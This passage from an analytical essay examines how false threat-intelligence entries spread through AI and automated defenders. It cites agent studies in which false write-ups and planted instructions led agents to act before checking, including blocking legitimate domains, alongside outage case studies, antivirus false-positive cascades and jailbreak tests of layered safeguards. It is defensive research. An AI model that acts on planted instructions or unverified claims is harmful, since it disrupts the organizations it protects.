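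The real vulnerabilities show more clearly when a false claim works. All of them score at least 8.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about Log4Shell and two other famous flaws, from 2022 and 2024, which many people had written about before its training. It adopted all seven false claims about the inner workings of products whose flaws became public only after that training. The remaining false claim was about the database program Redis. An earlier model had adopted it, but Opus 4.6 had enough information about Redis to reject it.

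### The Verification Boundary

To explain this pattern, Park and colleagues sort claims by what an agent could use to refute them, and call the result the Verification Boundary. Let S be the material the agent has in front of it, such as source code, and K what the model learned in training. The classification has three levels:

1. A claim is code-verifiable if S is enough to confirm or refute it. Agents rejected almost all false claims of this kind.
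2. A claim is knowledge-verifiable if S does not settle it but K is enough to judge whether it is plausible. Here the outcome depended on the model, and newer models rejected some claims that older ones adopted.
3. A claim is runtime-dependent if neither S nor K is enough, usually because the answer depends on how some outside component behaves when it runs. All the tested models adopted false claims of this kind.

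On this account, better models help more with claims that general knowledge can settle, as in the Redis case, than with claims for which the evidence is missing.

The level of a claim also depends on where the agent looks. In one challenge, the models adopted a false claim about a database when the researchers gave them the write-up directly. When an agent worked through the same challenge with its full set of tools, it rejected the claim after finding code that contradicted it. None of the agents did the extra work needed to check a runtime-dependent claim, such as finding out exactly which version of a component was installed or running it to see what happened. Park and colleagues accept that agents able to do this could settle some of these claims. The weakness may therefore lie partly in the agents' habits, and a newer model that experiments more could shrink the third category without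 knowing more about the product.

The classification is also partly circular. For the real vulnerabilities, the researchers assigned the levels partly based on which claims the models had adopted. A claim that fools every model therefore tends to be labeled runtime-dependent, which makes it less surprising that runtime-dependent claims fool every model. Assigning the levels before running the agents would be a stronger test. However, the contrast between well-known and recent vulnerabilities supports the same conclusion and does not depend on the labels.

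### Telling the agent to check

Park and colleagues tried two mitigations. The first, verification prompting, instructs the agent to separate claims it can verify from claims it cannot. They tested it on five challenges in which the agent had adopted the false claim every time. With the new instruction, adoption fell to zero in four of them and to about zero in the fifth.

The agents marked the claims as unverified, without discovering that they were false, and went back to the source code, which gave them another way to solve the challenge. An agent that follows this instruction with no other source to check becomes more cautious but gets no closer to the answer. An AI defender often has no such source, and it must block an address or leave it open while the accusation is still unverified. Either choice can be wrong.

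The second mitigation was to have the agent retrieve several documents and compare them. Park and colleagues report that this reduced adoption substantially when the library contained correct documents, though they give no figure. When the library contained none, the agent had nothing useful to compare. The researchers also mention, but did not test, that an attacker could publish several false write-ups that agree with one another.

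An agent is safest when it reads only well-established sources. It loses little information this way when researching a famous flaw like Log4Shell, but those sources may not yet cover a flaw that became public this morning, which is when the agent most needs outside help. Park and colleagues therefore recommend that when a plan depends on a single claim the agent cannot verify, the agent treat the plan as provisional and seek more evidence or human review.

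### What an AI defender can check about a feed entry

The agents in *Poisoned Playbooks* were trying to break into programs, and they read long technical arguments, but a feed entry may be little more than an address and a label. Even so, the Verification Boundary suggests which false entries a careful AI defender could catch.

If the entry flags a domain that the organization has used for years, like the payroll server in the earlier example, the organization's own traffic logs can serve the same purpose as the source code in the experiment. The model may also recognize the name of a large, well-known service. If the domain was registered yesterday, neither the logs nor the model's training will help, and the defender can do little except decide whether to trust the feed.

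This affects the four aims differently. An attacker who wants to hide an attack can choose a domain with no history, as in Jia and colleagues' example, so nothing contradicts a reassuring report. An attacker who wants to cut many organizations off from an important service has to accuse something they know well. False reassurance should therefore be easier than false accusation against defenders that check reports. The difference disappears for defenders that don't check, such as a system that simply enforces a blocklist.

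Barnes's simulations suggest that AI agents often act before checking the evidence. Each agent could isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account during the attack. Depending on the model, only 37.5% to 54.2% of these actions came after the agent had fetched trusted evidence about the machine, domain or account in question. In 45% to 82.5% of the incidents, the agent took at least one wrong action, such as blocking a legitimate domain.

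When the models acted, they all identified the real threat, but they also acted against things that had nothing to do with it. They took fewer than half as many wrong actions as right ones. GPT-5.2 was the hastiest, usually taking its first action around the fourth of 15 steps, and it was wrong at least once in 82.5% of incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and had the lowest rate, 45%. All the incidents contained planted instructions, so we can't tell from these results how many of the wrong actions the models would have taken without them. An agent that blocks without checking will also act on a false entry that it could have refuted by checking its own logs.

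Attacking AI agents make similar mistakes. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes decoy systems that feed false values, such as fake credentials, to an attacking agent called ARTEX. In 55 of 110 valid runs, the researchers extracted a planted value from the agent's work, and in 30 of those the agent reported it as genuine. In another seven, it recorded the value but questioned it.

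The agent's doubts came from consistency checks, for example when it noticed that a server returned the same secret every time. The agents in *Poisoned Playbooks* never tried this kind of experiment, which needs no prior knowledge of the system. But doubt about one item did not always extend to the others. In ten runs, the agent reported that something was a decoy or a trap, and in five of these it still presented a planted value as genuine. An AI defender that catches one false entry in a feed may likewise act on another.

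## How one error reaches many defenders

A false entry that fools one AI defender may harm only the organization that defender protects. In a cascade, one error spreads to many systems through broadcast, copying or feedback.

In a broadcast, one source sends the error to everyone who receives from it:

*source → defender A, defender B and defender C*

The defenders need no contact with one another, and they all receive the error at about the same time.

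In copying, one defender adopts another's verdict:

*defender A → defender B → defender C*

Only defender A misjudges the evidence. B and C never look at the evidence and simply trust the verdict they receive.

In feedback, a defender's output returns to the source as new evidence:

*source → defender A → source → defenders A, B and C*

The entry now seems better supported than before, although nobody has observed anything new.

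When a feed's operator deletes an entry it has found to be false, the effect depends on how the error spread. If it spread only by broadcast, the next update removes it from every defender that follows the feed. If it spread by copying, a company that adopted the verdict last week still has it, unless the company also copies withdrawals. If there is feedback, the deletion may not last, because defenders that have not yet updated keep reporting that they blocked the domain, and those reports may cause the operator's software to list it again.

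The three routes therefore need different remedies. An operator can prevent a harmful broadcast by checking entries before releasing them. Copying is harder for the operator to control, so recipients have to check verdicts themselves or at least know whose verdict they are relying on. To stop feedback, the source has to disregard reports that its own entries caused.

### Cascades and repeated attacks

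Many defenders can also fail together without a cascade. Suppose an attacker sends the same phishing email to 500 companies, and it gets past the AI defender at each one. The defenders fail on the same day and perhaps for the same reason, but none of them passed an error to another.

One can tell the two apart by asking whether the later failures would have happened without the first error. Companies that block a domain because a feed lists it would not have blocked it otherwise, whereas the companies in the phishing example would have let the email through regardless of what happened elsewhere.

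A broadcast can be hard to tell from a large attack while it is happening, because both can make many systems fail at once. In November 2025, Cloudflare engineers mistook a broadcast from their own database for an attack.

### Two accidental broadcasts

Cloudflare's network carries and protects the traffic of many websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers can block requests based on the score. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request used to calculate the score. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it across its network so that the model can keep up with new bots.

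Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of how a faulty version of this file caused an outage on November 18, 2025 (all times are UTC):

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions in the database that supplies the file. As a result, the query that builds the file began to return duplicate rows.
2. The file normally lists about 60 features, and the software that reads it accepts at most 200. The faulty file exceeded this limit. Cloudflare's systems sent it to the whole network anyway, and customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28.
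3. Cloudflare was moving customers from an older proxy, the software that handles each request, to a newer one. The newer proxy crashed when it read the file, and visitors saw error pages. The older proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore got large numbers of false positives.
4. The engineers were changing the database one part at a time, so at first some of the files were good and others faulty. The network recovered and failed again until every part of the database was producing faulty files.
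5. At 14:24, the engineers stopped the distribution of new files. By 14:30 they had sent out an earlier, correct version, and most traffic was flowing again. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

The outside monitoring company ThousandEyes reports in its *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) that within minutes of the outage starting, a significant percentage of the Cloudflare-dependent services it monitors were returning errors.

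The engineers had changed the database gradually, which is normally a sensible precaution, but this didn't protect anyone because each file it produced went to every machine at once. The gradual change also made the cause harder to find. The network kept recovering and failing, which looked like an attack, and the engineers suspected a huge flood of hostile traffic. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time.

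Cloudflare's outage only partly supports the earlier argument that a shared failure is quick to notice and correct. An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, and a single replacement file restored most traffic within minutes. But the engineers took almost three hours after detection to deploy that file, even though they controlled both the source and the network. A hospital that receives a false entry through two intermediaries would have a harder time tracing it.

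The older proxy's failure is the closer parallel to a poisoned feed because the proxy kept producing scores that looked like ordinary output, whereas a crash is obvious. Customers whose rules ignored the score saw no effect, while those who used it to block traffic automatically turned away real visitors.

The security company CrowdStrike caused a larger failure on July 19, 2024. Its software runs on customers' computers and receives frequent updates that describe suspicious behavior to watch for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty update for Windows at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that were online in those 78 minutes and received the update crashed. Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* that Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, less than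 1% of all Windows devices.

The update required the software to examine a 21st piece of data when the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody had noticed the mismatch. The program that checked updates also expected 21 pieces, and all the earlier tests and updates accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. Four earlier updates of the same type had therefore worked without revealing the problem.

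Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike did not report that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online until July 29, ten days later. A false entry in a feed would usually be easier to undo, because an organization can unblock an address without repairing a computer. But if an AI defender has already disabled accounts or deleted files because of the entry, removing the entry will not restore them.

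Both incidents were accidents. They show how fast and how far a broadcast can carry an error, but they give little evidence about whether an attacker could introduce one. The faulty files came from the companies' own systems, so an attacker would have had to break in to plant them, whereas many threat feeds accept material from outsiders. CrowdStrike's faulty update was also separate from its AI models and would have crashed the computers without them. A well-made false entry would not crash anything, so it might do less damage per hour but go unnoticed for longer.

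### Copying among antivirus companies

Some of the clearest evidence of copying comes from antivirus companies. In 2009, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to label it malicious, and then uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the file, according to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist.

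Kaspersky repeated the test with more files in early 2010. It created 20 harmless files, labeled ten of them malicious and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal again over the following days. After ten days, as many as 14 other companies had flagged the ten files. Later accounts differ on the number of files. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a reprint of a 2015 Reuters article, gives ten, while a statement by Kaspersky Lab (2015) gives 20. Both are consistent with the original post, since Kaspersky made 20 files but mislabeled only ten.

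The ten files without a false label could have served as a control group. If other companies had flagged them just as often, Kaspersky's labels would not explain the result. The post does not give the results for these files, but it does say that some of the false positives probably came from aggressive heuristics, which are rules of thumb that flag a file because it resembles malware.

The rival company ESET, which had not flagged any of the files, thought that "up to 14" exaggerated the problem. ESET pointed out on its blog, WeLiveSecurity, that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. At least one had flagged them all, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner. ESET also noted that a company might temporarily add a detection because of another company's reputation, then remove it after an analyst examined the file.

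But ESET also raised the possibility of a longer-lasting effect. At least two products reportedly went on to flag a trivial program built with the same compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) and the same settings. These products may have learned to flag something the compiler leaves in every file, in which case the false labels would have spread to files that nobody had labeled.

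The two companies soon settled most of their differences. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and David Harley of ESET agreed that false positives can spread from one vendor to another. They did not blame VirusTotal, whose operators had never endorsed using it as a substitute for checking files.

Another Russian company, Dr.Web, ran a similar test some years before 2015. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, described it to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs. Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told it they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged the files immediately. A week later, half of the products flagged them, although Dr.Web had never done so.

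Sharov concluded that many products were following others. This is plausible, but the test is weaker evidence of copying than Kaspersky's because no one had planted a false label. The first seven products must have made the mistake by themselves or copied it from one another, and some of the later ones may also have made it by themselves. If so, the results mix copying with separate failures, and Sharov's account doesn't show how much of each there was. His account is also a recollection from an interview, not a published study.

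### Copying as a division of labor

Sharov called it unacceptable for a product to follow others without its customers' knowledge. Some of Krebs's readers disagreed. One, kurt wismer, asked why a company should distrust malware intelligence that reputable experts share freely. He argued that companies that really work together divide up the files, and that analyzing every file twice would defeat the purpose. Another, Robert, added that more than 100,000 new samples appeared every day, too many for any company to analyze, so a company could either accept others' results or let more malware through.

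Security companies have a strong reason to rely on one another's analyses. Suppose 100,000 new files appear each day and ten companies can each analyze 10,000. If they divide the work and trust one another, they can cover every file. If two companies have to analyze each file independently, the ten can cover only 50,000. Companies that copy one another's results can protect their customers from malware that someone else has already identified, but if they copy every result, each company's mistakes spread to the other nine.

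The argument supports relying on an analysis that a colleague has done. It does not justify counting the same analysis 14 times because 14 companies repeat it. It also does not cover a company that copies a verdict from a second company that copied it from a third. The first company may think it is relying on a colleague's work when the colleague did none. Robert made a similar exception for companies that rely entirely on others' analysis, and he thought those companies deserved to go out of business.

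A recipient can also check a verdict without repeating the analysis. Sharov described testing suspicious files against a large collection of files known to be clean. This takes little effort and catches the most damaging errors, which are false labels on widely used programs. But Sharov admitted that Dr.Web had false positives too, because no company can collect all the clean files in the world.

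### How a verdict can confirm itself

Feedback can make a false entry seem well supported even if every participant follows reasonable rules. Suppose the operator of a feed rates an entry as high-confidence once ten organizations have reported it. One false report arrives about a harmless domain. Twelve customers automatically block everything on the feed, and their software reports each block to the operator as a sighting of the domain. The entry now has 13 reports, so the operator rates it as high-confidence. Another 200 customers, who block only high-confidence entries, then block it too, and their software's reports bring the total to 213.

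Nobody in this example has examined the domain since the first report. The operator could have avoided the mistake by asking whether a customer would have sent the report if the feed had never listed the domain. The answer is yes for a report that a computer contacted the domain and then started sending out stolen files, but no for a report that the customer's firewall blocked the domain because it was on the list.

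Product reviews created a similar loop among antivirus companies. Securelist explained that magazines often ordered cheap tests with hundreds of thousands of files. Testers could examine only some of the files, so they classified the rest partly by whether existing scanners flagged them. A product could therefore lose points for correctly ignoring a harmless file that its competitors had flagged. Its maker then had a reason to flag the file too, and doing so made the file look more malicious to the next tester.

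WeLiveSecurity mentioned a test that counted a file as malicious if at least four scanners flagged it. Dr.Web's clean files would have met this standard on the first day, when seven products flagged them. Kaspersky blamed the testing method and wanted tests that observe how products respond when malware runs. ESET answered that the real problem was the failure to check the files, which could spoil any kind of test.

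Attackers can also use a feedback channel directly. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes such attempts against Gmail's spam filter, which learns partly from users' reports. Spammers submitted large numbers of reports marking spam as legitimate, so that the filter would let more of it through. Bursztein, then a researcher at Google, counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but did not say whether any succeeded. The attempts show that attackers know about such channels and use them, although they are not examples of a filter's own verdicts being fed back to it as confirmation. If one had worked, the changed filter would have spread the error to Gmail's users.

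Bursztein recommended limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data. He also advised comparing each newly trained model with the previous one, and testing it on a fixed set of examples that it must classify correctly before release. He advised against letting feedback trigger a penalty directly. The system should first judge whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals.

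### Deliberate attacks on antivirus companies

In 2013, attackers misled Microsoft's antivirus systems, and the errors spread by broadcast and copying. On March 7, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag three harmless programs, including an installer for a Brother printer. The company corrected the error within eight hours, but it had already affected hundreds of thousands of customers. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013), written by two Microsoft employees, explains the cause. On March 6, someone had sent in hundreds of clean files containing fragments of antivirus companies' own detection patterns. Microsoft's automated systems classified these files as malicious and generated rules that also matched the genuine programs.

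Microsoft broadcast the error to its customers, and the error also spread by copying. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), the slides for the same talk, reports that many companies reshared the crafted files and created detections for them. One of Microsoft's partners copied a false detection and then itself flagged a harmless file. But the attackers had sent the files to VirusTotal and included fragments of several companies' patterns in them, so some companies may have been fooled without copying anyone. If so, this was partly a cascade and partly the same attack on several companies.

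There were also signs of feedback. In August 2013, two crafted files from the attacks turned up in the test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products. Companies had passed the files to services that collect samples, which had passed them on to testers and other companies. Batchelder and Jia warned that this inflates the value of worthless files and encourages companies to detect them. Microsoft responded partly by changing its automated rules to stop giving files "credit" for being detected by other companies.

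The attackers' motive is unclear. Batchelder and Jia assumed the attackers were looking for weaknesses in the automated systems, perhaps to prepare a more damaging attack. The two searched three months of data for signs that someone had used Microsoft's products as a weapon, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

*The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (Kaspersky, 2015) describes an attack on the author's company, Kaspersky Lab, similar to the one on Microsoft. For several months in 2012, the company received altered copies of popular programs through VirusTotal and other channels, judged them malicious and stored them in its database. The errors appeared only in November, after the real publishers had released new versions that resembled the stored files. Kaspersky's products then flagged the Steam gaming program, among others. Because of this delay, the company might have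 found nothing wrong if it had checked the stored entries against the programs customers were using when the altered files arrived.

In August 2015, a Reuters article reprinted by iTnews reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab of carrying out such attacks itself. They said the company had spent more than ten years tricking rivals into flagging harmless files, mostly between 2009 and 2013. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The former employees said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying his software.

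Kaspersky Lab denied that it had ever run a secret campaign of this kind and called such actions unethical, dishonest and illegal. Eugene Kaspersky called the accusations "complete nonsense". The company denied the accusations again two weeks later, when Reuters asked about emails that the company thought might not be genuine. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the attack on Microsoft, and Batchelder declined to comment on whether the company was involved. The public experiment of 2010 shows that Kaspersky knew how easily false labels spread, but everyone who had read about the experiment knew this too. The attacks of 2012 and 2013 are well documented, but the accusation against Kaspersky remains unproven.

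### What is known about AI defenders

Jia and Batchelder described systems that analyzed files and wrote detection rules automatically, but did not call them AI. Apparently no one has publicly confirmed a case in which someone deliberately poisoned shared threat intelligence and the error then spread through AI defenders. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because confirmed cases of poisoning rarely become public. Antivirus companies discussed the attacks of 2012 and 2013 at a private meeting in Berlin, and much of what the public knows about the attacks comes from a few companies that chose to talk.

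The closest known case involving machine learning concerns ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. It found that someone had used a program to produce many variants of one file, which were uploaded to VirusTotal within a short time. Some variants could not run but were still classified as members of the family, according to the vulnerability database AVID (2023). *added VirusTotal case-study*, an entry written for a collection of attacks on AI by the US nonprofit MITRE, also reports that several companies adopted this classification and that the variants poisoned the data used to train models to recognize the family.

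Neither account reports any harm to customers or establishes what the uploader wanted. The variants also came from real ransomware, so blocking them would not have deprived anyone of a useful program. A false label on harmless software would be more serious. In an experiment, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues added small malicious-looking patterns to harmless programs so that antivirus products would flag them, and showed how the resulting labels could poison machine-learning detectors trained on them.

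## Correlated failure: why agreement can mislead

The last two steps of the argument are that defenders that share an error cannot correct one another, and that failures that happen together do more harm than the same number of separate failures. How far either is true depends on how strongly the failures are correlated.

Two systems have correlated failures if they fail on the same occasions more often than they would by chance. Suppose two organizations each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of years. If they always fail together, both fail in 1% of years. For two systems with the same chance *p* of failing, the correlation places the actual figure on a scale between these two cases:

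*correlation = (chance that both fail − p²) / (p − p²)*

The correlation between two organizations' failures is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If each organization fails in 1% of years and they fail together in 0.2% of years, the correlation is (0.2 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.19.

The systems may fail together because they share a source of error, such as a false entry in a feed that both use, or because they are similar, like two models that different companies trained on much the same reports. The reason cannot be determined from the correlation alone, but it affects how the failures can be repaired. Deleting a false entry can correct every defender that relied on it, whereas retraining one of two similar models does not fix the other.

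### When failing together is worse

Suppose 100 organizations each have a 1% chance per year of a harmful false block. On average, one organization fails per year, whether or not the failures are correlated. If the failures are independent, no organization fails in about 37% of years, exactly one fails in another 37%, and five or more fail in only about 0.3%. The chance that all 100 fail in the same year is 0.01^100, which is effectively zero. If the organizations instead all fail exactly when one shared list fails, none fail in 99% of years and all 100 fail in the remaining 1%.

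If the organizations are online shops that each lose a day's sales, the expected loss is the same whether their failures are independent or shared. Correlation matters more if the organizations back one another up, like hospitals that send urgent samples to a neighbor. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of failures, so that ten failures do 100 times as much damage as one. The expected damage is then about 2 units a year for independent failures and 100 units for shared ones. The square is only an illustration, but shared failures are worse on average whenever damage grows faster than the number of failures.

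Shared failures can also cost less. If most of the cost is in finding the cause, 100 organizations that each fail once a century need an average of one investigation a year when they fail separately, but only one a century when they fail together. The fifth step of the argument therefore holds for hospitals, payment systems and others that rely on peers that are still working, but not for every group of organizations that share a feed.

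### Three feeds out of ten

An organization can try to protect itself against false entries by requiring several feeds to agree. Suppose it subscribes to ten feeds and blocks whatever at least three of them list. Each feed has a 5% chance of wrongly listing a given harmless domain. If the feeds are independent, the chances are:

- No feed lists the domain: 0.95¹⁰ = 59.87%
- Exactly one lists it: 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 31.51%
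- Exactly two list it: 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ = 7.46%

The 45 is the number of pairs among ten feeds. These three cases have a total probability of 98.8%, so the rule wrongly blocks the domain about 1.2% of the time.

Now suppose four of the feeds resell the same supplier's list. The supplier wrongly lists the domain 5% of the time, and the four copies then satisfy the rule by themselves. In the other 95% of cases, at least three of the remaining six feeds must make the mistake, which happens 0.22% of the time. The chance of a false block is therefore 5% + 95% × 0.22%, or about 5.2%. Requiring three of the ten feeds to agree produces slightly more false blocks than trusting the supplier alone.

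Requiring five feeds to agree would reduce the error rate to 1.3%, because at least one other feed would have to make the same error as the four copies. If all ten feeds were independent, the same rule would have an error rate of only 0.006%.

The organization could instead count the four copies as one source and still require three sources. The rule would then err about 0.4% of the time, but it would miss more attacks. If each supplier lists a given malicious domain 30% of the time, the rule catches 48% of them when it counts the copies separately and 35% when it counts them once.

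The same figures show how misleading agreement can be. Suppose 1% of the domains an organization checks are malicious, and four feeds list a domain it is checking. Each feed is six times as likely to list a malicious domain as a harmless one (30% against 5%). If the feeds are independent, they multiply the odds that the domain is malicious by 6⁴, or 1,296, which raises the probability from 1% to 93%. If they are copies, they multiply the odds only by 6, and the probability is about 6%. Galloway and colleagues warned about this illusion of consensus.

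The example also bears on the fourth step, that defenders cannot correct one another. When the supplier wrongly lists a domain, there is a 74% chance that none of the other six feeds lists it. Those feeds are right, but they do not expose the error because the rule counts only votes to block. Even if the rule counted the absence of a listing, it would be weak evidence of an error because feeds overlap so little.

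### The effective number of independent sources

A set of correlated sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) analyzed this for sources that give estimates and found that the limit on their combined precision tends to be remarkably low.

One can derive the effective number by asking how much the sources' average error varies. Let *n* sources each have an error with variance *v*, and let *r* be the average correlation between pairs of sources. The variance of their average error is

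*(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

For *m* independent sources, it would be *v / m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

In the example, ten feeds form 45 pairs. The four copies account for six of these pairs, each with a correlation of 1, and the rest have a correlation of 0. The average correlation is 6/45, or 0.133, so the effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.133), or about 4.5. This is less than the number of suppliers, seven, because one supplier has four of the ten votes. Counting that supplier's feeds once would raise the effective number to seven.

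Adding sources has a limited effect if they are as correlated as the existing ones. As *n* grows, the effective number of sources approaches 1/*r*, so with an average correlation of 0.133, even a thousand feeds would be equivalent to fewer than eight independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used this formula for language models that judge other models' answers, and found that ten such judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. They warn that the number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, because the pattern of shared errors matters as well as the average correlation. The feeds illustrate this. Suppose all ten feeds repeat a single source for 13.3% of domains and are independent for the rest. The average correlation is again 0.133, but the rule makes far fewer mistakes than it does with the four copies:

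| How the ten feeds get their entries | Effective number | Harmless domains wrongly blocked | Harmless domains listed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 1.2% | Almost none |
| Four resell one supplier | 4.5 | 5.2% | Almost none |
| All repeat one source for 13.3% of domains | 4.5 | 1.7% | 0.7% |

The last arrangement produces fewer false blocks, but it is the only one in which all ten feeds are ever likely to be wrong at once. The effective number helps an organization avoid counting copies as separate sources, but to know its error rate, the organization also has to know which feeds copy from which.

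### Programs that fail together without copying

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and engineers run all the versions and take the majority's answer. Engineers had hoped this would make software more reliable. If two versions each fail once in a thousand cases and their failures are independent, both fail on the same case only once in a million.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* is a well-known test of this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. In 1984 the researchers ran every version on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly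 tested reference program.

The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

The students had not copied from one another, and versions from different universities shared many failures. Some students had misunderstood the same geometry. Four, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small program, and that N-version programming can still be useful even though it is less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts.

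Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separate work does not guarantee independent failures. For each input, they consider the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it, which one can think of as the input's difficulty. If one picks two versions at random, then

*chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty*

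The variance is zero only if every input that comes up is equally difficult. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never met. Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no version fails, and each version fails on 10% of the remaining inputs. The average failure rate is 0.1%, so independence predicts that two versions fail together on 0.0001% of inputs. They actually fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% = 0.01% of inputs, 100 times as often.

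A newly registered domain is hard for AI defenders to judge, so two defenders with different feeds and models may both get it wrong. On the hardest inputs, a majority vote can even raise the error rate. If three defenders each independently have a 60% chance of being wrong, their majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

AI systems that write programs show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI agents. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many versions drew the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Majority voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It removed errors that only one of the three versions made, but groups in which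 two versions shared a mistake failed up to 419 tests.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that, across 224 programming problems, voting among five versions of a program achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model had written all five, voting achieved less than 30%. Correlated failures reduce the value of a second opinion but do not eliminate it. The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong if it means that partly dependent defenders can never correct one another.

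### Choosing defenses with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that all versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered developers who use different methods, so that an input that is difficult for one version may be easy for another. They showed that this reduces the chance of versions failing together, and that in theory they can fail together even less often than independent versions would.

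Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the theory to intrusion detectors, which watch a network for attacks. For detectors A and B,

*chance that both miss an attack = (A's miss rate × B's miss rate) + covariance*

The covariance is positive if the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones that B tends to miss, and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. As an example, take two equally common types of attack. Detector A misses 10% of the first type and 50% of the second, or 30% on average. The table shows three possible partners for it:

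| Second detector | Misses, first type | Misses, second type | Average misses | Missed by both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness as A | 10% | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Slightly better than A, same weakness | 5% | 45% | 25% | 11.5% |
| Opposite weakness | 50% | 10% | 30% | 5% |

If the detectors failed independently, the predicted rate would be 9% for the first and last partners. The detector with the opposite weakness is the best choice, although another has a better average. An organization that ranks products by average performance and buys the top two may therefore end up with a poor pair. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each category of attack, because an average hides the differences between categories.

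The averages also assume that the attacker does not choose between the two types of attack. A shared weakness does more harm when the attacker can choose. An attacker who knows that detector A and its twin are both weak against the second type will use only that type, and 25% of attacks will then get past both detectors instead of 13%. If A is instead paired with the detector that has the opposite weakness, the attacker gains nothing by choosing, because 5% of attacks of either type get past both.

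Whether additional copies help depends on what the attacker has to do. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an attacker who must guess a separate password for each of several servers needs several times the effort, but one who finds a flaw in software that all the servers run needs hardly any more. Similarly, in the earlier feed example, an attacker who wants a domain blocked has to mislead three feeds if they are independent, but only one supplier if four feeds resell its list. The 5% error rate is irrelevant to such an attack, because the attacker chooses which supplier to mislead and tries until it works.

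Products from different vendors can share the same weaknesses. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that two organizations can have separate staff, management and budgets, as standards for independent software checks require, and still license the same AI model. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which a checker misses a particular builder's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from elsewhere. A ratio above 1 means that the checker shares the builder's blind spots. The ratio applies to one checker and one builder, so a checker may be independent of one builder but not of another.

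### Seven layers of AI safeguards

Companies often place several safeguards around a language model, hoping that one will stop what another misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven such safeguards with 100 harmful requests. An automated attacker searched separately for a way to get each request past each safeguard, and the researchers recorded which requests succeeded. They ran the whole search three times.

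The strongest safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, let only 3% of the attacks succeed. Among the other six, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When the researchers ran the attack several times with no safeguard, the results had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this level by more than 0.026, which is well within the measurement error. The correlations between safeguards are therefore not good evidence that they share weaknesses.

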